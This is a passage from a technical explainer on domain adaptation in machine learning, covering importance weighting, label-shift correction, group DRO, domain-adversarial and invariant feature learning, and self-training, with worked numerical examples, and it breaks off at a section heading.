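Suppose the developer trains the discriminator on n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs, and it outputs the probability g(x) that an input came from the target. By Bayes' rule, as *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives step by step,

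$$g(x) = \frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_T\,p_T(x) + n_S\,p_S(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

If group B contributes 100 of the 1,000 source inputs and 100 of the 200 target inputs, the discriminator should give each input in the group a 0.5 probability of coming from the target. The odds are then 1, and multiplying them by 1,000/200 gives the correct weight of 5. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) stresses the practical benefit of being able to estimate the ratio with standard classification software.

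The discriminator has to be well calibrated, because accuracy alone doesn't ensure correct weights. A probability of 0.99 gives odds of 99, and 0.999 gives odds of 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change a weight tenfold. Lipton and colleagues call the use of logistic regression to estimate the weights a heuristic, with no theoretical guarantee that they are correct.

### Domains that barely overlap

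The weights help less when the domains are easier to tell apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives an example with two round normal distributions in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), each with standard deviation 1. Logistic regression has the right form for this problem, yet its estimates of the ratio were clearly wrong. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava (2023) attributes such failures to a shift between the inputs used to train the discriminator and those used to evaluate it. To address this, he adds artificial distributions that overlap with both domains.

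Weighting would fail here even with the exact ratio. The average squared weight for these two distributions is e¹⁸, so the effective sample size is about one for every 66 million source examples. The weights are also unbounded, a case that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses.

A similar limit applies to any pair of domains. If a discriminator is right on 99.9% of each domain, the region it classifies as target contains 99.9% of the target inputs but only 0.1% of the source inputs, so reweighting gives an effective sample size of about one for every thousand source examples. Zech's team could identify the hospital from an X-ray at least this reliably, so weights based on the full images would have been useless.

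Sometimes only one group is missing from the source. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers photographs of birds in which the source has no waterbirds on water but the target does. Reweighting can't make up for the missing group, because it has no source examples to weight. The method assumes that each combination of bird and background looks the same in both domains, and that the developer knows every target image's background. The source includes landbirds on water, so the developer knows what they look like, and the rest of the target's water images must show waterbirds. The method estimates the groups' proportions in the target by matching distributions.

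### Irrelevant features and pretrained networks

Each feature that shifts makes the weights more variable, even if it is unrelated to the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate the effect in a simple model. Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source, and its target density is 1 + τ(2x − 1), so τ measures how far the feature has shifted. In large samples, each irrelevant feature multiplies the excess loss from weighting by 1 + τ²/3. With τ = 0.5, one such feature increases the excess loss by about 8%, and 50 of them multiply it by about 55.

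One remedy is to learn a small set of features from the source labels and compute the weights from those features alone. On six datasets, this method was more accurate than three variants of it. On one simulated dataset, the learned features with no weights gave an accuracy of 84.8%. Weights computed from all the original inputs lowered this to 81.6%, while weights computed from the learned features raised it to 91.1%.

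The benefit mostly disappeared with pretrained networks. Jiao and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, using three sources for training and the fourth as the target. Target accuracy was:

| Target | From scratch, plain | From scratch, weighted | Pretrained, plain | Pretrained, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 59.2% | 76.6% | 95.8% | 85.9% |
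| Caltech | 35.3% | 56.9% | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| Webcam | 52.5% | 67.8% | 100.0% | 83.4% |
| DSLR camera | 71.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |

The weighted method also trains its features differently, so the weights may not explain the whole difference, whether the method does better or worse than plain training. But a developer would normally start from a pretrained network, and in that case plain training was 10 to 17 points better on three of the four targets.

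### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, each example's weight depends only on its class: w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y). The developer therefore has to estimate only one number per class, however complicated the inputs are. The target labels are missing, but Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate the target class proportions from the classifier's predictions.

Sensitivity and specificity carry over unchanged under label shift. If π is the share of positives in the target, the share of inputs that the classifier calls positive is

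$$r = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi).$$

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of positives and 90% of negatives, and it calls 14% of target inputs positive. If π is the true share of positives in the target, then 0.14 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = 0.04/0.8 = 5%. The estimate is lower than 14% because most of the positive calls are false positives.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of source examples that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j. Let μ be the shares of the classes among its target predictions. Then

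$$\mu = Cw, \qquad w = C^{-1}\mu.$$

In the earlier example, where positives fall from 50% of the source data to 5% of the target data, the weights are 0.1 for positives and 1.9 for negatives. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as the developer measures C on labelled source data held out from training.

Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these weights. If its probabilities are calibrated on the source, the developer can adjust them without retraining. A source probability p becomes

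$$p' = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)},$$

where w₁ and w₀ are the weights for positives and negatives. A source probability of 0.9 becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.19) = 0.32. The adjustment keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a case now needs a source probability above 0.95 to be more likely positive than negative.

The estimate of π is less precise when the classifier separates the classes poorly. Solving the two-class equation means dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. With 1,000 target inputs, the standard error of π is 1.4 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove that with many classes, the error similarly grows as the smallest singular value of C shrinks. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes at all, C has no inverse. Their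 algorithm therefore keeps equal weights when the smallest singular value is below a chosen limit.

Sampling error can make a weight negative. If the classifier called only 8% of target inputs positive, fewer than the 10% expected from false alarms alone, the estimate of π would be −2.5%. Training with a negative weight would reward mistakes on that class, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that best fit the equations instead of inverting C. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes other methods, including one that pulls the weights towards 1 and a maximum-likelihood method that uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions.

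### When the assumption is wrong

If label shift doesn't hold, the correction can be wrong. Suppose 5% of patients are positive in both domains, but a new scanner makes healthy patients look different and specificity falls to 80%. The classifier now calls 23.5% of patients positive, and the equation gives π = 17% instead of 5%. The mistake can't be detected from this estimate alone, because any rate of positive calls between 10% and 90% gives a valid π.

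To test for label shift using the inputs, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source examples by class and comparing their features with those of the target. If label shift holds, the two should match except for sampling error. Tachet des Combes and colleagues think label shift doesn't hold in most practical applications, such as training on synthetic images and testing on real ones, and assume it only for learned features.

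Covariate-shift weights fail under concept shift because they change how much each input counts but don't change its label. In the earlier two-feature example, the source classifier follows feature B, which becomes unreliable in the target. The features disagree on 23% of source inputs and 62% of target inputs, so source inputs where they disagree get a weight of 2.7 and the rest get 0.49. The classifier's weighted source error is 11%, but its target error is 70%. Training on the weighted data would still produce a classifier that follows B.

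### Why weights fade in long-trained networks

Weights affect training by changing how much each mistake counts. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no mistakes to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had almost no effect. When the predictions for each weight were combined by majority vote over nine random seeds, different weights gave the same label to 82% of test images on average. Networks that differed only in their seed agreed on 78%.

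The explanation comes from linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the training classes, long training moves the boundary towards the one with the widest margin between them. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, and multiplying an example's weight doesn't move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a formal theory of the effect for deep networks.

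An L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, restored part of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on a penalty that developers usually set for other reasons. Changing the number of examples had a clearer effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss didn't reverse this. They suggest that discarding examples could replace weighting when the training set is large enough.

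How much this matters depends on how long the network is trained. Byrd and Lipton point out that Lipton and colleagues trained for only 10 passes in their label-shift experiments on CIFAR-10, whereas some networks needed up to 200 before their accuracy settled. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, and the most extreme weights still had some effect on it after 100. Adjusting the predicted probabilities after training avoids the problem, provided they are calibrated.

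*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment and found that the effect of weighting disappeared after about 230 passes. The L2 penalty again restored some of it, but not when the training classes were unbalanced. Vo also tested covariate shift by changing the ratio of cats to dogs within a combined "animal" class. Weighting made no difference, but this is weak evidence because every model, including one trained without any shift, was right only about 50.3% of the time.

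### Training for the worst group

All these weights require a known target domain, or at least a sample from it. Sometimes a developer knows only that the mix of groups may change. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) prepares for every possible mix by minimising the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_g[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

where θ are the model's parameters, g is a group and ℓ is the loss. The loss on any mix is an average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Of the two classifiers for groups A and B, this rule prefers the one with errors of 12% and 15%, because its error stays at or below 15% whatever the mix.

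*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents a practical algorithm that keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model using them. This adds less than 5% to training time.

In the Waterbirds dataset, birds are pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group. On CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. Group DRO at first left accuracy on the worst group at 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. The networks fitted every group's training examples almost perfectly, so no group had a high loss for group DRO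 to reduce. A much stronger L2 penalty or earlier stopping prevented this near-perfect fit.

Sagawa and colleagues then compared three methods, tuning the penalty and stopping time for each. "Equal sampling" draws equally often from every group, which is a fixed form of weighting. MultiNLI is a text task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets, was:

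| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image tasks, fixed weights achieve most of the gain. On MultiNLI, only group DRO helps. Fixed weights slightly lower accuracy on the worst group there, because the smallest group isn't necessarily the hardest.

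Recent tests confirm the gain but show how much it depends on having the right groups. On an income-prediction task in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56%. The paper's extension, which allows for changes within each group, reached 61%, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Group DRO's guarantee covers new mixes of the same groups, but not changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested such changes by altering the make-up of the minority group between training and testing. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one of the best methods on the original CelebA dropped by about 35% on the changed version.

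Someone also has to label the groups. Some methods train without these labels, but in the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even these use group information to choose the final model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several methods with little data and very strong shortcuts, as is common in medicine. An automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the minority group was very small. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO. Tuning also became unreliable because the validation data had too few minority examples. With ten such examples, changing one prediction moves the group's measured accuracy by ten percentage points.

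## Learning features that match across domains

Reweighting works poorly when the domains barely overlap. An alternative is to change how the classifier represents its inputs so that the two domains look alike. The HΔH bound motivates this approach, because two of its three terms are small if the features make the domains hard to tell apart and still allow a low source error. But the third term, λ, also depends on the features, and training can raise it unnoticed.

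### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known method of this kind is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts:

- The feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, its features.
- The label classifier predicts the class from the features.
- The domain discriminator predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target.

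A training step goes as follows:

1. The extractor computes features for some labelled source inputs and some unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label classifier predicts classes for the source inputs, which gives a label loss L_y.
3. The discriminator predicts the domain of every input, which gives a domain loss L_d.
4. The label classifier changes to reduce L_y, and the discriminator changes to reduce L_d. The extractor changes to reduce L_y and *increase* L_d.

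The combined loss for n source and n′ target inputs is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} L_y^i \;-\; \alpha\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} L_d^i + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i \in T} L_d^i\right),$$

where α sets how much matching the domains counts relative to classifying the source correctly. The extractor and label classifier minimise E, while the discriminator maximises it. If training succeeds, the features are still good for classifying source inputs, but the discriminator can't use them to identify the domain. The developer then discards the discriminator and uses the other two parts on target inputs.

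Standard software trains every part of a network to reduce one loss, which would lead the extractor to help the discriminator. Ganin and colleagues avoid this with a gradient reversal layer between the two. On the way forward, the layer passes the features on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by −1 before the gradient reaches the extractor. (The gradient tells each parameter how the loss would change if the parameter rose slightly.) The extractor's parameters θ_f therefore follow the update

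$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

where η is the step size. Suppose that for one parameter the label gradient is −0.2 and the domain gradient is −0.6, so raising the parameter would help both the label classifier and the discriminator. With α = 0.1, the bracket is −0.2 + 0.06 = −0.14, and the parameter rises. With α = 0.5, it is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, and the parameter falls, although this makes the source classes harder to predict. In an earlier paper by Ganin and Lempitsky, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies by −α instead of −1, so α weakens the signal to the extractor without slowing the discriminator's own learning.

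Ganin and colleagues illustrate the method with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target domain is the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary small network classified the source points accurately but misclassified some of the rotated ones, while DANN classified every point correctly in both domains. On real data from 12 pairs of Amazon product categories, DANN's average accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the same network without a discriminator.

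### Matching averages and covariances

Other methods compute a distance between the two sets of features directly, add it to the label loss, and need no discriminator. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages after a function φ has mapped the features z into a much larger space:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_S[\phi(z)] - \mathbb{E}_T[\phi(z)] \big\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z_S, z_S')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z_T, z_T')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_S, z_T)].$$

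Here k(z, z′) is a kernel, which measures similarity as the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′), so the formula can be evaluated without computing φ. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²). The formula adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues treat MMD as one of a family of distances, each defined as the largest difference between the domains in the average value of any function from a given set. For MMD, the set contains functions of limited size in the kernel's space.

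CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the covariance matrices C_S and C_T of the d features:

$$\text{CORAL} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript F stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Some versions also match the means.

CORAL is simpler than MMD but misses more differences between domains. Like the discrepancy for linear models with squared loss, the CORAL distance is zero between a feature that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often and one that follows a standard normal distribution. MMD with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1 does detect the difference, since MMD² = 0.568 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.551 = 0.044.

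### Adding the predicted class

All these methods match the features of the two domains as a whole, so they could match the source's cats with the target's dogs. The conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) tries to prevent this by also using the classifier's predictions: it multiplies every feature by every class probability and gives the discriminator the results. If the features are (2, 5) and the classifier gives the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the discriminator receives (1.8, 4.5, 0.2, 0.5). Features of likely cats and likely dogs occupy different positions in this list, which makes it easier for the discriminator to detect a difference between domains that affects only the cats.

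The predictions are computed from the features, though, so they add no independent information about the target's classes. If the features already have the same distribution in both domains, so do the products of features and predictions, so CDAN can't detect that the classifier has confidently labeled all the target's dogs as cats and all its cats as dogs.

### A perfect match that ruins the classifier

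A low source error and perfectly matched features don't guarantee a low target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* with an example where each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have positive labels. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have positive labels. A classifier that labels inputs positive between −½ and 1½, and negative elsewhere, is right on every input in both domains, so λ is zero.

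Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and no discriminator or distance can tell them apart. But the source is now positive above ½ and the target is positive below ½. The source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8, for example, both become 0.8, although the first is positive and the second negative. Whatever a classifier predicts at 0.8 is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the same holds at every other point. Hence, for every classifier h on these features,

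$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) = 1.$$

The classifier with no source error misclassifies the entire target domain. The HΔH bound still holds, but λ has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer limits the target error.

A different map would have worked. If the extractor adds 1 to source inputs but replaces each target input x with 2 − x, both domains are again uniform between 0 and 1, and now both are positive above ½. Both maps give zero source error and zero distance, but the target error is 100% with the first and 0% with the second. The maps differ only in how they treat the target's labels, which the developer doesn't have, so DANN's loss is the same for both.

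Shortcuts cause the same failure in a less contrived way. In the earlier two-feature example, feature B predicts the label better than feature A in the source but much worse in the target. The two features also agree less often in the target, so a discriminator given both features can tell the domains apart, but not one given only B, which is positive for half the inputs in each domain. An extractor that keeps only B therefore matches the domains perfectly, with 5% source error. Keeping only A also matches them perfectly, but with 20% source error, so training selects B and the target error is 70%. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) makes the same criticism of DANN, CDAN and MMD, saying that they often align features such as the background of a photograph instead of those causally related to the label.

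### What different class proportions force

The target error can be high even with the best possible map if the classes occur in different proportions. When source and target features have the same distribution, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of inputs positive in both domains. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half the source cases but only 5% of the target cases are positive. A classifier with no source errors labels half the cases in each domain positive, so at least 45% of target cases are false positives. Labeling fewer cases positive lowers this figure but adds at least as much source error, so the two error rates always add up to at least 45%. The unadapted test in that example had an error of only 10% in each domain.

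Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers features that match imperfectly. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$d_{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits. Let d_JS(Y) be the distance between the class proportions of the two domains and d_JS(Z) the distance between their features. If d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z), every classifier h on those features satisfies

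$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y) - d_{JS}(Z)\big)^2.$$

The proof goes from the true class proportions in the source domain to the predicted ones, then to the predicted proportions in the target domain, and finally to the true ones there. The middle step can't be longer than the distance between the two domains' features, because the predictions depend only on the features. Each outer step is at most the square root of the classifier's error in that domain. If the features are close together and the true class proportions are far apart, the error must therefore be large in at least one domain.

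When class proportions differ between domains, bringing the features closer together raises the minimum combined source and target error. Once the source error is near zero, almost all of that minimum is error on the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended this result to any number of classes and to CDAN.

The bound is often loose. For proportions of 50% and 5% with perfectly matched features, it gives 10%, while the direct argument gives 45%. In the example with the shifted intervals, half the inputs are positive in both domains, so the bound is zero although the errors add up to 100%. Equal class proportions therefore do not guarantee success.

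Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three collections of digit images with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations, and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This is consistent with better matching eventually forcing errors on the target, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

### Correcting the class proportions first

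One reply is to match the features within each class instead of overall. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the condition generalised label shift:

$$p_S(z \mid y) = p_T(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

Generalised label shift requires each class to have the same distribution of learned features in both domains, whereas ordinary label shift requires this of the raw inputs. Under the generalised version, a drawing and a photograph of a dog may look different as long as the extractor gives them similar features.

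Feature distributions can match across domains within each class or overall. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that no feature map can achieve both if the class proportions differ between domains, provided that no class's feature distribution is a mixture of the others'. The overall distribution is a mixture of the class distributions, so combining the same class distributions in different proportions gives a different overall distribution.

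Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore match the target's features to a reweighted source, using the class weights from ordinary label-shift correction. If positives fall from 50% in the source to 5% in the target, the reweighted source also has 5% positives, so the discriminator can no longer use the difference in proportions to distinguish the domains. Because the features keep changing, the algorithm re-estimates the weights after every pass through the data and averages them with the previous weights.

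If generalised label shift holds exactly, the classifier's error on each class is the same in both domains. Each domain's total error is a weighted average of these class errors, so it can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the class proportions. The algorithm therefore also trains the label classifier to give every class equal weight.

On 100 digit tasks with altered class proportions, the correction improved DANN on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and CDAN on 94, by 2.3 points. In a separate test that used the true weights, reweighting the discriminator's loss helped more than reweighting the label loss. On digits with unbalanced source classes, DANN's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.5% when only the label loss was reweighted, and to 94.4% when only the discriminator's loss was. These figures are the best target accuracy at any point in training, which a developer without target labels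 couldn't identify.

The correction is also circular, which may matter more. The weight estimates are reliable if the features already satisfy generalised label shift, but the algorithm needs good weights to find such features. Even perfect weights may not be enough. In the example with the shifted intervals, both classes make up half of each domain, so the correct weights are all 1. The algorithm would estimate these weights correctly and the features would match perfectly, but the classifier would still be wrong on every target input. Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and the same region in both domains, but this assumption can't be checked without target labels.

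### Several source domains and no target data

Domain generalisation has no target features to match, but comparing several source domains can show which relationships are stable. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the link between cows and grass varies, and a classifier shouldn't rely on it. Pooling the photographs would hide this variation.

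Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features Φ on which a single classifier v is the best possible in every source domain at once. Writing R_e for the average loss in domain e, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,v} \sum_e R_e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in \arg\min_{v'} R_e(v' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

For the usual losses, this amounts to requiring that a given feature value implies the same label probabilities in every domain. The approaches differ in what they hold fixed:

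| Approach | What must be the same across domains |
|---|---|
| DANN, MMD, CORAL | The distribution of features, p(z) |
| Generalised label shift | The distribution of features within each class, p(z \| y) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The label probabilities given the features, p(y \| z) |

Matching p(z) across domains can discard a feature that the classifier needs. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a cause of the label has a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in another. The cause affects the label in the same way in both domains, but a method that matches distributions would have to drop or distort that cause.

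The exact problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \beta \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial s} R_e(s\,\Phi) \Big|_{s=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

Here Φ produces the final score, s multiplies that score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If multiplying all the scores by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in some domain, the classifier isn't optimal there, and the objective adds a penalty.

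In a variant of the two-feature example, suppose feature A matches the label 80% of the time in each of two source domains, while B matches it 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. A classifier that follows B and always gives its answer a probability of 90% is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second. The derivatives are −0.11 and +0.11, so the penalty is about 0.024β. A classifier that follows A with a probability of 80% has no penalty, but its total log loss is 1.00, compared with 0.65 for the classifier that follows B, so it is better only when β exceeds about 15. If B matched the label 95% of the time in both source domains, its penalty could also be zero, and no value of β would favor A. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, stresses that the method depends on such variation between domains and builds training sets in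 which the shortcuts vary in strength.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an artificial shortcut. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the target:

| Training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
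|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on pooled sources | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM performed almost as well as a network that received no colour information, even though its training didn't specify that colour was the problem. The theoretical support is weaker, because the guarantee covers only linear models and requires more source domains as the number of features grows. For 100 features and a representation that keeps 50 dimensions, it requires about 52 domains. The researchers couldn't prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

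The main objection to IRM is that it rarely helps on standard benchmarks. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks, giving every method the same architecture and amount of tuning. Ordinary training on the pooled sources did at least as well as the specialised methods. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports DomainBed averages over six datasets of 70.9% for ordinary training, 70.6% for IRM, 70.0% for MMD and 71.8% for CORAL. *ERM++* (2023) later showed that ordinary training, tuned more carefully, beat the specialised methods of the time.

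These benchmarks may not be a fair test of IRM's central idea. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, changing the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well in such cases. But IRM did little better than ordinary training on Colored MNIST too, averaging 52.0% compared with 51.5%. Model selection could account for this, since choosing among trained networks by source accuracy favours those that use colour. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) found that IRM's error on coloured digits was about 65% when the relationship between colour and label could change in the least favourable way. This was much better than the 95% for ordinary training but worse than guessing.

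### Partial invariance

IRM also fails if the process that produces the label changes, because the same causes then no longer imply the same label probabilities. Goddard and Xiang (2026) show in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* that a weaker kind of stability can be enough. Unlike IRM, their method needs unlabelled inputs from the target domain.

The method relies on a *consequence* of the label whose behaviour is stable. Suppose that a disease raises the level of a substance in the blood. Among patients of a certain age, the level averages 8 in those with the disease and 3 in those without it, at every hospital. The risk of disease at that age may vary freely between hospitals. If p is the risk at a new hospital, the average level among its patients of that age is

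$$\mathbb{E}_T[\text{level} \mid \text{age}] = 8p + 3(1-p).$$

The new hospital can measure the left side of the equation without any diagnoses. If it is 4, then p = (4 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 20%, even if the risk at the source hospitals was 60%. Label-shift correction uses the same calculation, but here the developer solves it separately for each age. In general, the method splits the label probabilities into a part that the source labels determine and a part that the target inputs determine.

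Kouw and Loog's conclusion that nobody can adapt to concept shift without target labels still holds in general. Goddard and Xiang avoid this limit by assuming that some features depend on the label in the same way in every domain. Their method needs k − 1 such features for k classes, although a variant that assumes a particular formula for the label probabilities needs only one. The developer doesn't have to know which features these are, because the algorithm tries different combinations and penalises those whose behaviour varies between source domains. However, it can't check whether a feature that is stable across the source domains is also stable in the target.

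In simulations with two classes, the method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The simulated data were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, so a physical experiment is more informative. Goddard and Xiang used measurements from a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from a lamp passes through filters to sensors. The task was to classify the brightness of the lamp's green light into three levels, and the domains differed in how often each level occurred. The neural-network version of the method outperformed every alternative with each of the three domains as the target.

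None of those alternatives used the unlabelled target data, and the comparison included neither DANN nor the reweighted matching of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of partial invariance from the benefit of using the target's inputs. The method also suits tables of meaningful measurements better than images, because the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of features.

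## Adapting on the model's own predictions

If a source classifier is right about most target inputs, its predictions can stand in for the missing target labels. Self-training uses them this way:

1. Label the target inputs with the current classifier. These predicted labels are called pseudo-labels.
2. Keep the pseudo-labels the classifier is confident about.
3. Retrain on them, with or without the labelled source data.
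4. Repeat with the new classifier.

### When self-training recovers and when it doesn't

Suppose a scanner gives each patient a single reading. In the source domain, three healthy patients have readings of −1, 0 and 1, and three ill patients have 4, 5 and 6. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two class averages, at 2.5, and labels everyone above it ill.

The target hospital's scanner adds 2 to every reading, so healthy patients now have 1, 2 and 3 and ill patients 6, 7 and 8. The source boundary classifies five of the six patients correctly but labels the healthy patient at 3 as ill. Suppose self-training keeps only pseudo-labels for readings at least 1 away from the boundary, which drops the readings 2 and 3. The remaining readings average 1 for healthy and 7 for ill, so the boundary moves to 4, which puts all six patients on the correct side. Another round moves it to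 4.5, midway between the classes.

If the scanner adds 5 instead, healthy patients have readings of 4, 5 and 6. All six target patients are well above 2.5, so the classifier labels all of them ill and keeps every label. No example labelled healthy remains to pull the boundary up, so every later round repeats the same three mistakes. Adding the source data to the training set moves the boundary only to 3.5, which is still below every healthy patient.

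The confidence rule can itself cause the failure. If the scanner adds 3, the source boundary labels only one healthy patient correctly, the one at 2. Self-training on all six pseudo-labels still finds a correct boundary after one round. The confidence rule discards the patient at 2 for being too close to the boundary and keeps the wrong label on the patient at 4, which leaves no examples labeled healthy.

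Shortcuts cause a different kind of permanent error. In the earlier two-feature example, all the source classifier's pseudo-labels match feature B, so retraining on them raises the classifier's confidence but leaves its target accuracy at 30%.

### Consistency training

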